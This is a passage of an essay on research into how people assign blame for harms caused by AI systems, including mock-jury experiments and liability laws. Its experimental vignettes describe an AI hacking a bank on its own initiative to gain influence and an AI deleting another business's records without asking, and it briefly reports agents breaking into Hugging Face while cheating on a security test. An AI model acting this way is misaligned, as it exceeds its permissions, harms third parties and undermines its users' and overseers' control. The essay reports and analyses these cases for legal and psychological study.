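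- how much each was to blame
- how far each could have foreseen it
- how likely the outcome would have been without each one's contribution (the counterfactual question, where a low number means that the contribution was essential).

The 50 people in the first experiment blamed the AI far more than Henry (78 against 45) and saw it as much more of a cause of the outcome (80 against 42). They also thought that the AI was better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38), and that the outcome would have been less likely without the AI (16) than without Henry (38).

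### Whose idea the crime was

The AI did the hacking, so participants may have blamed it simply for being closest to the harm. To find out, Carro and Lagnado varied how much it decided for itself. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

- **Low agency:** Henry, a "malicious user", tells the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank.
- **Medium agency:** Henry asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack the bank.
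- **High agency:** Henry mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank on its own initiative.

The low-agency version is a case of misuse, in which a person uses an AI to do harm. The other two are cases of misalignment, in which the AI does something harmful that its user never asked for.

| Version | Party | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood without them |
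|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | Henry | 82 | 87 | 81 | 24 |
| | AI | 62 | 47 | 52 | 22 |
| Medium agency | Henry | 51 | 50 | 42 | 41 |
| | AI | 80 | 74 | 69 | 19 |
| High agency | Henry | 48 | 49 | 41 | 48 |
| | AI | 78 | 73 | 69 | 29 |

Participants blamed the AI about 27 points more when the hacking was its own idea. Closeness to the harm can't explain the difference, because the AI hacked the same bank in every version. Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI following orders seems to have little freedom to do otherwise, so people shift the blame to whoever gave the orders. But they did not measure how free the AI seemed, and the word "malicious" may also have raised Henry's ratings in the misuse version.

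Participants blamed the AI no more for choosing both the goal and the means than for choosing only the means. Their blame seems to have depended on who chose the crime. Oddly, they blamed Henry just as much for talking about his campaign as for asking the AI to make money. But he was the only human they could rate, so anyone who felt that a person must be at fault had nobody else to blame.

### The same crime with the roles reversed

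In the third experiment, 160 people read about an AI that gave Henry the instructions. In one version, a "rogue" AI told him to hack the bank. In the other, the AI told him only to make money, and the hacking was his idea. The table combines these ratings with those from the previous experiment, so each row compares an AI and a person in the same role.

| Role | Cause: AI | Cause: person | Blame: AI | Blame: person |
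|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the bank on instructions | 62 | 84 | 47 | 87 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 80 | 93 | 74 | 94 |
| Told the other to hack the bank | 56 | 82 | 57 | 87 |
| Told the other only to make money | 27 | 51 | 26 | 50 |

Participants blamed the person more than the AI in every role. The gap was widest (40 points) when the hacker was following instructions. A person can refuse a chatbot's instruction to rob a bank, whereas an AI that obeys its user may seem to be doing what its makers built it to do. In the Path Model's terms, the person had more capacity to prevent the harm. The gap was half as wide when the hacker had chosen the crime, which fits this explanation.

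### Adding the developer

None of these participants could rate the AI's maker. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the misuse and medium-agency misalignment stories. About 80 people read each story.

In the misuse story, the developer's safety tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment story, the developer had not done enough testing, and experts said proper tests could have predicted the failure. Henry had also left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping.

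| Story | Party | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Henry | 86 | 88 | 71 | 59 |
| | AI | 54 | 49 | 53 | 24 |
| | Developer | 78 | 78 | 81 | 29 |
| Misalignment | Henry | 38 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| | AI | 73 | 68 | 61 | 19 |
| | Developer | 82 | 82 | 62 | 28 |

The developer neither gave the order nor touched the bank, but participants saw it as a major cause in both stories. In the misalignment story, they blamed it even more than the AI. (Carro and Lagnado's discussion has this the other way round, but their ratings are clear.)

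Participants blamed the AI 19 points more when it came up with the crime itself, and if anything they blamed the developer slightly more too. This fits poorly with Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons that a machine's independence excuses the people behind it.

Both developers had behaved badly, however, so the experiment can't show how people would judge a careful one. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the quality of the design. Its 520 participants read about a patient who died after a hospital AI wrongly gave them low priority. In some versions, the system reliably followed the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and somebody understood its abilities and limits. In others, it failed these requirements. These failures led participants to hold the hospital's IT staff, who had designed the system, and the board that commissioned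 it more responsible, but didn't change how they judged the AI or the nurse operating it. The effects were modest, explaining 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings, but they match what Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha found with discriminatory explanations.

People may also be more willing to blame the maker of an AI than the person who trained a human worker. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, told 298 people about a patient who harmed herself after a session with either an AI therapist or a human helpline worker. Participants blamed an uncaring human worker far more than the founder who trained the staff, but they blamed an uncaring AI and the founder of the company that developed it about equally. They also thought the AI's founder could foresee the harm better than the AI could. With only about 50 people per version, the study could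 have missed a small difference in blame between the AI and its founder, but the contrast with the human worker is large.

#### Ignoring a test and not running it

The developer that ignored its test results and the one that tested too little received similar ratings for both blame and causation (78 and 82 on each measure). The first was rated higher on foreseeability (81 versus 62). If the similarity in blame is real, a company doesn't reduce its blame by avoiding tests that might show a danger. The Path Model would explain this by obligation, since a developer that should have tested can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

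But Carro and Lagnado never compared the two developers in the same story. The developer that ignored its results always appeared with a criminal user, while the one that tested too little always appeared with an AI that chose the crime itself. The criminal user might have drawn some blame away from the first developer and hidden a real difference between the two. To find out, researchers would have to compare stories that differ only in the developer's conduct.

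#### Whether the developer took blame from the user

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that the developer's presence made participants judge the user, but not the AI, less harshly. In the misalignment story, blame for Henry, the user, was 36 with the developer and 50 without, while blame for the AI was 68 with the developer and 74 without. Only the drop for Henry was statistically significant. That does not show that blame fell more for Henry than for the AI, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two drops. In the misuse story, blame for Henry did not fall (88 with the developer, 87 without).

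Even the fall in Henry's ratings in the misalignment story is doubtful, because only the version without the developer included his plan to fund a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. The first experiment left out the campaign, so it is a closer comparison. Henry's ratings there were 45 for blame and 42 for causation, only 9 and 4 points higher than with the developer present. Neither difference is significant by the published figures. However, Henry left the AI unsupervised only in the story with the developer, which ought to have raised his blame and could have hidden a larger fall. The safest conclusion is that participants also blamed the developer and may have blamed an innocent user slightly less.

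Asked the counterfactual question, participants who read about the developer thought the misuse would probably have happened without Henry (59), which is puzzling because they also saw him as its strongest cause. They rated the likelihood without the developer at only 24. Perhaps they thought somebody else would sooner or later have misused such a dangerous system. Taken literally, their answer about Henry would give him a defence in court, where a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. It would be a poor defence for the developer (29). *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* also cites a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

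### Splitting the AI in two

The last experiment comes close to testing what happens when people learn how an AI agent works. Its 160 participants read that such agents usually combine a large language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, with an "agentic tool", which carries them out. The language model directed the tool to hack the bank, and the tool stole the passwords and moved the money.

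When Henry had ordered the hacking, participants blamed him (93) much more than the language model (48) or the tool (50). When he had asked only for money, they blamed the tool most (79), then the language model (70), and Henry far less (28). Their ratings of causation in that case followed the same order, with the tool at 78, the language model at 69 and Henry at 25.

Carro and Lagnado point out that people tend to pick the party nearest the outcome when both parties are of the same kind, such as two humans or two pieces of software. An engineer might well disagree with the participants, since the language model made the plan and the tool may be little more than software for sending commands. The wording could also have influenced the participants, who read that the tool had acted "autonomously".

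Participants who learned about the AI's two parts blamed them about as much as others blamed the whole AI (74). Carro and Lagnado report that learning about the parts made the AI seem less of a cause, but they compare the whole AI's rating of 80 with the language model's alone, 69. The average for the two parts is 74.

The technical description reduced blame for Henry the most. His blame was 28, compared with 45 in the first experiment, which told the same story without the description. The description lowered his blame more clearly than the developer's presence did, although it added no other person to blame. Perhaps a vague request seems less important once people have read about the many steps that followed it. However, this comparison isn't randomised, because Carro and Lagnado recruited each group separately. Participants in the last three experiments were also about eight years older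 on average than those in the first two.

### Working beside an AI

Many employees share their work with an AI, whereas Henry could leave his to work alone. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people about bank employees who approved loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing showed which team member was at fault.

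Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two team members. In all four studies, they gave the employee more of it when the teammate was an AI. In a study with 602 people, the employee's score was about 65 out of 100 when working with an AI and between 51 and 54 with a human colleague, whether the mistake was serious or only involved wrong file numbers. Participants who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI, by 7 points in one study and about 10 in two others. This is the reverse of the self-serving bias that Moon and Nass studied.

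Nyilasy and colleagues tested three explanations for the extra responsibility participants gave the employee. Threat to self-worth did not explain it, since participants who imagined working with an AI did not feel significantly more of that threat. Perceived autonomy explained it better. Participants thought the employee had more freedom to act than the AI, and this accounted statistically for a little under half of the extra responsibility. Perceived mind explained none of it. Participants saw less mind in the AI (3.6 out of 7) than in a human colleague (4.6 to 5.0), but those who saw less mind in the teammate did not give the employee significantly more responsibility.

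If that is right, an expert could think an AI is very capable of planning and remembering and still hold its human partner responsible, because the AI has no authority to decide anything. This would also help explain why perceived mind was so inconsistently related to the company's share of the blame in Joo's studies.

The comparison somewhat favored autonomy over perceived mind, however. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider as responsibility, between the same two team members, and similar formats tend to produce similar answers. They rated mind on an ordinary scale, for the teammate only, and in a different study. The mind score also averaged perceived agency and experience, although Dawtry and Callan found that only perceived agency helped to explain blame for robots.

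The slider also made participants divide a fixed total of responsibility between only two parties. Participants who blamed the company that sold the AI or the bank that bought it could not say so, and some of the extra responsibility they gave the employee may belong to the company or the bank. Mock jurors face a similar problem when they have to reassign an AI's share of fault.

### When people know who broke the rule

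Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had to guess who was at fault, whereas Meier and colleagues made clear who had broken a norm. Their 628 participants read about driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently and either broke a norm or kept to it. Participants put more blame on humans and machines that broke a norm than on those that kept to it, and in the first two studies this difference was no larger for humans than for machines. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans.

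This seems to contradict Carro and Lagnado's role-reversal experiments, where people blamed an AI less than a person for the same crime. But in those experiments too, breaking a norm added a similar amount of blame for both. Telling the other party to hack the bank, instead of just to make money, added 37 points to blame for Henry and 31 for the AI. Participants blamed the AI less whether or not it broke a norm. Meier and colleagues may have found no such general leniency because their machines acted on their own, while Carro and Lagnado's AI always dealt with a person who could influence it or obey it.

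The three sets of results are compatible if people first ask who broke the rule. If only one party broke it, people mostly blame that party, whether human or machine. If they can't tell who broke it, they suspect the human, who seems freer to decide. They also tend to blame the human more when both broke it, as when Henry ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out. Awad and colleagues found the same for drivers who shared control with a car. A developer that skips its tests has broken a rule of its own, so people can blame it no matter how independently its AI behaves.

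Nobody has tested whether experts follow the same pattern. Carro and Lagnado recorded participants' age and gender, and Nyilasy and colleagues also recorded their politics, but neither team reports participants' technical background. Meier and colleagues' abstract doesn't mention it either. Experts might consider more parties who could be to blame. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents, considers the agent, its owner, the user, the organisation that deployed it, and the developers of the underlying framework, who gave the agent unrestricted power to run commands on a computer. Someone who knows that an agent can only use the access it has been given might first ask who gave Henry's AI access to a bank.

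## Mock jurors told that an AI cannot be at fault

Participants in the experiments on AI agents could blame the AI as much as they liked, but American jurors can't assign it any fault because an AI system never appears as a party on a verdict form. Jurors who privately think the AI was at fault have to assign that fault elsewhere, and a real verdict doesn't show where. In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues let 199 mock jurors blame the AI and then took that option away.

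### Four lawsuits, each judged three times

Each mock juror judged two of four invented lawsuits. In all four, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company behind it.

- **Fake kidnapping:** In the full version of the voice scam, a fan of the TikTok influencer makes the fake recordings, one with the AI system and the rest with ordinary voice-cloning software, and shares them on a forum. A scammer whom the police never find plays one of them to her husband.
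- **Weight-loss plan:** A man asks a fit friend for a diet. The friend passes on an AI system's plan, including its warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor, and suggests fasting as well. The man has a kidney condition, ignores the warning, and ends up in hospital because of the fasting.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An author emails his unpublished novel to a friend for feedback, and the friend uploads it to the AI system. The company trains the system on the upload, other users get it to reproduce long excerpts, and the author loses his book deal.
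- **Data loss:** Two business owners share a server. One gives the AI system the password and asks it to speed up his website. Without asking anyone, it deletes the other's records, which he had never backed up.

Before judging anything, participants learned what counts as fault in a negligence case. A party is at fault if a reasonably careful party would have acted differently, doing so would probably have prevented the harm, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. A surgeon who doesn't wash his hands meets all three conditions if the patient dies of an infection.

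Participants then divided 100 per cent of the fault in each case three times:

1. among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system
2. among the victim, the user and the deployer, after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault
3. among the same three parties, after learning how the law turns fault into money, with a calculator that showed what each defendant would owe.

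They saw their earlier answers each time, so any change was probably deliberate and not a lapse of memory.

The "deployer" in these cases, Z Inc., had also developed the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues treat the two roles as one party because a developer and a deployer are usually both companies, which can settle by contract who pays what. Any fault assigned to the deployer is therefore also assigned to the maker, and the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a company that trains a model and a business that uses it. But according to the findings in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, developers of the most powerful models routinely use such contracts to shift liability to businesses with limited ability to test the model or make it safe.

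### How fault becomes money

What a victim actually receives depends on how the law treats the victim's own fault and on what happens if one defendant can't pay. For a victim who has lost $100,000, the main rules work like this:

| Rule | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | The court deducts the victim's share of the fault | A victim 10% at fault gets $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | A victim with any fault gets nothing | A victim 1% at fault gets $0 |
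| Proportionate liability | Each defendant pays only for its own share | Deployer 20% at fault, user 80% but penniless: the victim gets $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect everything from any defendant at fault | Same case: the victim gets $100,000 from the deployer |

Contributory negligence survives in only four states and the District of Columbia, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026. Ten states generally use pure comparative negligence, under which even a victim who is 99 per cent at fault gets something. Thirty-five compromise by deducting the victim's share of the fault but generally awarding nothing once that share reaches 50 per cent (ten states) or exceeds it (25 states). Similarly, in some states a defendant has to pay the other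 defendants' shares only if it has most of the fault.

With any cut-off, a small difference in fault can cost someone a lot of money. The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). Someone 49.9 per cent at fault may recover a lot, while someone 50.1 per cent at fault recovers nothing.

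### Who blamed the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both of their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. Participants blamed it most often in the cases where it had clearly helped to cause the harm. They gave it some fault in about 40 per cent of answers about the leaked manuscript and 37 per cent of those about the data loss, compared with 16 per cent for the kidnapping and 10 per cent for the diet.

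Their explanations differed in how independent they thought the AI was. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". The second participant considered the company's role, as experts supposedly do, but still found the AI partly at fault.

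At the end, participants rated how far the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pain and pleasure (experience). The AI's share of the fault was at most weakly correlated with perceived agency (0.12) and experience (0.11), and both correlations could easily be due to chance. Both were stronger in Joo's fixed-sum study, perhaps because Joo asked about the AI in the story. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has no self-control might still suspect that a fictional system has some. Two-thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' participants also gave the lowest possible answer to both questions about experience, which left little variation to correlate with the AI's share of the fault.

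The Path Model of Blame predicted the division of fault better than perceived mind did. For each human party and the company, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether it had caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have done so. In two of the cases, the only question about the company was whether it had caused the harm. Nguyen and colleagues used these answers to rank the parties. Once the AI was excluded, a higher-ranked party got at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random.

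The answers were much worse at predicting how much fault each party got. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent by chance. This is to be expected, because two parties may both have been able to prevent a harm, but one far more easily than the other. Participants also took such facts on trust. In the data-loss case, they read that the company "could have easily built" a feature that asked for consent before deleting files, which an engineer might question.

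### Where the AI's share went

When participants were told that an AI system cannot be at fault, those who had blamed it had to reassign its share of the blame. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." This is the common belief about blame, but many participants responded differently.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it against two benchmarks. In the absolute benchmark, the deployer takes over the AI's whole share, much as an employer usually answers for an employee's negligence. In the proportional benchmark, the other three shares grow in proportion until they add up to 100 per cent. American courts often do this when a party can't pay. In a 1983 California case, two parties who were 10 and 40 per cent at fault ended up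 with shares of 20 and 80 per cent.

Three participants initially assigned 10 per cent of the responsibility for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40 per cent to the company, 35 per cent to the friend who uploaded the novel, and 15 per cent to the AI. One then gave the AI's share to the company, exactly matching the absolute benchmark. Another rescaled the remaining shares to 12, 47 and 41 per cent, reasoning that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The third ended with 25 per cent for the author, 30 per cent for the company and 45 per cent for the friend.

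The table compares the third participant's answer with the benchmarks. Each proportional figure is the original share divided by 0.85, the fraction of the fault that did not belong to the AI. The last two columns show what the author would receive under comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

| | Author (victim) | Company (deployer) | Friend (user) | Award if both can pay | Award if the friend has no money |
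|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute benchmark | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | $88,235 | $47,059 |
| Participant's answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If both defendants can pay, the participant's answer leaves the author with $15,000 less than the absolute benchmark and $13,235 less than the proportional one. If the friend has no money, the author gets $25,000 less than the absolute benchmark and $17,059 less than the proportional one. Under contributory negligence, the author would get nothing in any row, because this participant thought he was partly at fault from the start.

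The author and the friend gained 25 points between them, but only 15 of those came from the AI. The other 10 came from the company, whose share fell from 40 to 30 per cent. Ruling out the AI seems to have made this participant reconsider the whole case. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so it is hard to know how much of this kind of shift is just people changing their minds.

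Altogether, 97 answers gave the AI some fault. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73 per cent). It leaked to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). This measure excludes two answers that gave the AI all the fault and so couldn't be rescaled.

The larger figure depends on the view that the deployer should take the AI's whole share. Nguyen and colleagues discuss arguments for that view but don't commit to it. The absolute measure counts participants as leaking blame even if they only rescaled everyone's share. One participant did this with the manuscript, without changing their opinion of the author relative to the others. The 27 per cent is a better guide to how often jurors judged the victim or the user more harshly. Those cases make up about 7 per cent of all the answers in the study, since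 most participants never blamed the AI.

Even if jurors only rescale the remaining shares of fault in proportion, a victim can lose all compensation where the law bars recovery above a certain share. Suppose a juror thinks that the victim is 45 per cent at fault, the company 40 per cent and the AI 15 per cent. If the company takes over the AI's share, the victim can recover $55,000 of $100,000 in damages. If the juror rescales, the victim's share rises to 53 per cent, and in most states the victim gets nothing.

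These results fit poorly with the idea that the blame a machine loses goes to its maker. Learning that an AI is not a legal person differs from coming to see less of a mind in it. Still, it removed the AI as a culprit, and the company often received less than the AI's full share of the blame.

It is unknown whether experts would do the same. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, but Nguyen and colleagues report no measure of technical background or AI literacy. An engineer who initially gave the AI no fault would have none to reassign. That would prevent leakage, but it wouldn't necessarily leave the company with a larger share of the fault.

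### Whether jurors adjust fault to change the award

Jurors who know that a victim found 50 per cent at fault will get nothing may be tempted to set the victim's share at 49 per cent. Lawyers call getting round a rule in this way jury nullification. To test for it, Nguyen and colleagues randomly chose about two-thirds of the participants to learn a rule with a cut-off before dividing the fault for the last time. The rest learned only about comparative negligence and proportionate liability.

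Few participants crossed a cut-off. Of the 258 answers from people who had learned about a cut-off, 10 (4 per cent) crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 answers (2 per cent) did. None of the four rules tested had a significant effect alone, but together they raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

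Some of the changes still look suspicious. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to secure an award, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent, the point at which it would have to cover the user's share too. They assumed that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which isn't in the story. Nguyen and colleagues report that nobody who crossed a cut-off acknowledged the money, although one wrote that the deployer "should be fined at a higher rate".

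Other participants justified a larger share for the company by naming a precaution it could have taken. One asked whether the company could have trained the AI to ask about existing health conditions, and another said it should have stopped the AI from deleting data without permission. They may have thought of the precaution first, as an expert might, or wanted the company to pay and then looked for a reason.

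Real juries seem to adjust their findings much more. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, analysed 823 American jury findings from 2001 and 2005. States with a cut-off denied compensation to victims more than 50 per cent at fault, and nearly all the juries there probably knew about this rule.

| Victim's share of the fault | States without a cut-off | States with a cut-off |
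|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| 26–50% | 43.0% | 57.5% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.5% |

This is not an experiment, and victims who were mostly at fault have less reason to sue where they would get nothing. But if the only difference were that those cases were missing, every other range would have grown in proportion, and the share of findings in the lowest range would have risen to about 42 per cent. It stayed at 35 per cent, and the extra findings were all between 26 and 50 per cent, as one would expect if juries were lowering victims' share of the fault to keep it below the cutoff.

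An earlier mock-jury experiment suggests that juries can also reach the result they want by adjusting the damages. In *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998) told some juries about the cut-off but not others. The informed juries put more of the fault on defendants, so victims won more often, but these juries also awarded less money. The total cost to defendants was about the same. Nguyen and colleagues' participants couldn't change the award, because the damages were always $100,000.

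Their experiment may also underestimate nullification for other reasons. Participants had already divided the fault twice and could see their earlier answers, so changing them to get a preferred outcome would have looked inconsistent. They also decided alone, and the people they were judging were fictional. Many of their earlier answers were far from a cut-off. In the test of contributory negligence, only 23 per cent had given the victim between 1 and 20 per cent of the fault, the range in which Nguyen and colleagues thought jurors would be most tempted to change it to zero.

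### Making the deployer cover the user's share

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to the usual rules. They would hold two or more parties jointly and severally liable if the parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together unintentionally cause a harm that can't be divided between them. In Nevada and Oregon, defendants generally pay only for their own share, but both states already make a similar exception for some environmental harms, such as hazardous spills.

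The exception would matter most when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. In the manuscript case, the participant who put the company at 30 per cent would leave the author with $30,000 if the friend had no money. Under joint and several liability, the author could collect $75,000 from the company. He would still lose the other $25,000 because the participant assigned that share of the blame to him, and no rule about defendants can restore it. Blame shifted only to the victim in 23 of the 97 answers that had faulted the AI, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their exception would not help in those cases.

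It would also be useless if jurors found the company blameless. The participant who gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the data loss saw no separate fault in the company. If a juror like this later moved the AI's share to the user and the victim, no one could collect from the company for deploying the AI carelessly.

Treating the AI like an employee would deal with both problems. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury found an employee 19 per cent at fault and the employer 45 per cent. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent was enough to make the employer jointly and severally liable. If courts treated AI the same way, it could stay on the verdict form and the court would add its share to the company's. The author's share in the manuscript case would then have stayed at 10 per cent. But the law would first have to let jurors assign fault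 to something it doesn't recognise as a person.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for a harm if the model was defective and their own conduct helped to cause it. Those who paid could then claim contributions from the others. The bill would also rule out the defence that an AI acted autonomously, so a company couldn't blame its AI in court, but jurors could still blame the victim.

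An obvious objection to joint and several liability is that a party can pay far more than its share. If a jury put the victim at 10 per cent, the user at 85 and the company at 5, the company could owe $90,000 of $100,000 in damages. It could try to recover most of that from the user, but the problem arises because the user can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the cost could slow innovation at small and medium-sized AI companies, but argue that stronger incentives to prevent harm would be worth it.

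The experiment gives some reassurance to companies that worry jurors would assign them a little fault just so the victim could collect from them. Among participants who learned about joint and several liability, only 2 of the 58 answers that had assigned the company no fault changed to assign it some. However, participants didn't know whether the user could pay, and blaming the company as well helps a victim only if the user can't. Jurors in a real case might guess that a TikTok fan has less money than an AI company.

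Colorado's legislature fought over a related proposal in August 2025. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez wanted developers and deployers to be jointly and severally liable when an AI system broke the state's discrimination or consumer protection laws, according to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*. He argued that deployers may not know everything about the systems they buy. Business groups replied that developers don't control how customers adapt a system and can't see enough of the customers' data to know whether a decision is discriminatory. The head of a technology trade group said, "Someone should have liability. I don't think both should have liability." An official in the state's own IT office warned that the state could also face substantial liability if its vendors misused AI.

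The objection about control is weaker against Nguyen and colleagues' exception, which would apply only to parties that had been careless. But it still counts against treating developer and deployer as one party, because the two may know and control very different things. Colorado's negotiations broke down mainly over liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The law the state passed in 2026 divides fault by relative responsibility and adds no new joint and several liability, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*.

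## Laws that decide who answers for AI harm

American verdict forms do not let jurors assign fault to an AI, but a company can still argue in court that its AI, rather than the company, caused the harm. Laws differ in how much this argument can reduce what the company owes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada then refused the discount because its actual policy, on another page of the website, ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal member took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible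 for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of it against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Moffatt won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

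Some companies instead deny that the AI made the decision. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which families accuse the American insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to deny care that physicians had approved. The families allege that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had a 90 per cent error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. A rule against blaming the AI would not stop a company from using this defence.

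The table compares the main legal designs.

| Design | Can a company escape by arguing that the AI acted on its own? | What a maker can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| State bans on AI personhood | The AI cannot be a defendant, but the bans don't regulate the argument | Any ordinary defence |
| California's AB 316 | No | It could not have foreseen the harm, did not cause it, or somebody else was at fault |
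| Colorado's 2026 law | The AI gets no share of the fault | The deployer was more at fault, or used the system in an unintended way |
| EU product liability directive | Not if the product was defective | The product was not defective, nobody could have discovered the defect, or the victim was at fault |

### Should an AI be a legal person?

Companies are legal persons, and lawmakers could in principle make AI systems legal persons too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because they thought the idea overestimated what robots could do. Their objection is what we would expect if technical expertise makes people less likely to blame AI systems,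 but people who sign an open letter are not a random sample of experts.

Legal personhood could let victims claim compensation from an AI when no human is at fault, provided that the AI had money or insurance. It could also limit how much the company behind the AI has to pay. Suppose a company gives its AI €10,000 and the AI does €100,000 of damage. If only the AI is liable, the victim is left €90,000 short and the company loses only €10,000.

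The public seems torn about punishing AI systems. Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Respondents wanted to punish AI systems that caused harm, but didn't think punishment would deter the systems or give them what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let an AI own the assets it would need to pay compensation.

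Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. These laws change little in practice, because American tort law already didn't treat AI systems as legal persons, and they don't settle who should pay when an AI causes harm. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that an AI cannot be at fault, some jurors moved its share of the blame to the victim or the user. A ban on personhood could have the same effect if jurors hear only about the ban.

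Owners can also be liable for things that act on their own but aren't people, as dog owners are. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to sort AI systems by how risky they are and whether somebody is accountable for them. The proposal compares a city's advice chatbot to a Pomeranian and a system that controls a car to a pit bull. Both have owners who must pay for the damage, but the pit bull needs closer regulation. A freely copied open-source model is more like a fox, which people largely tolerate. The hard case is the wolf, a dangerous system with no accountable owner. By contrast, the agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a security test were known to be OpenAI's.

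The comparison with dogs is useful because nobody has to decide how much of a mind a dog has before making its owner pay.

### California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some developers had tried this defence, and calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

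AB 316 is narrow because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". In Matthias's elevator example, the manufacturer could no longer argue that the elevator had stranded the executive by its own decision. It could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the elevator would do, which was Matthias's point. In the Path Model's terms, the law bars a claim about the machine's agency but lets the company dispute whether it had the capacity to prevent the harm.

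Under AB 316, a defendant can also still blame the user or the victim. When mock jurors blamed an AI less, they sometimes blamed these people more, so the law may not shift much blame to makers. No published experiment seems to have tested a jury instruction based on it.

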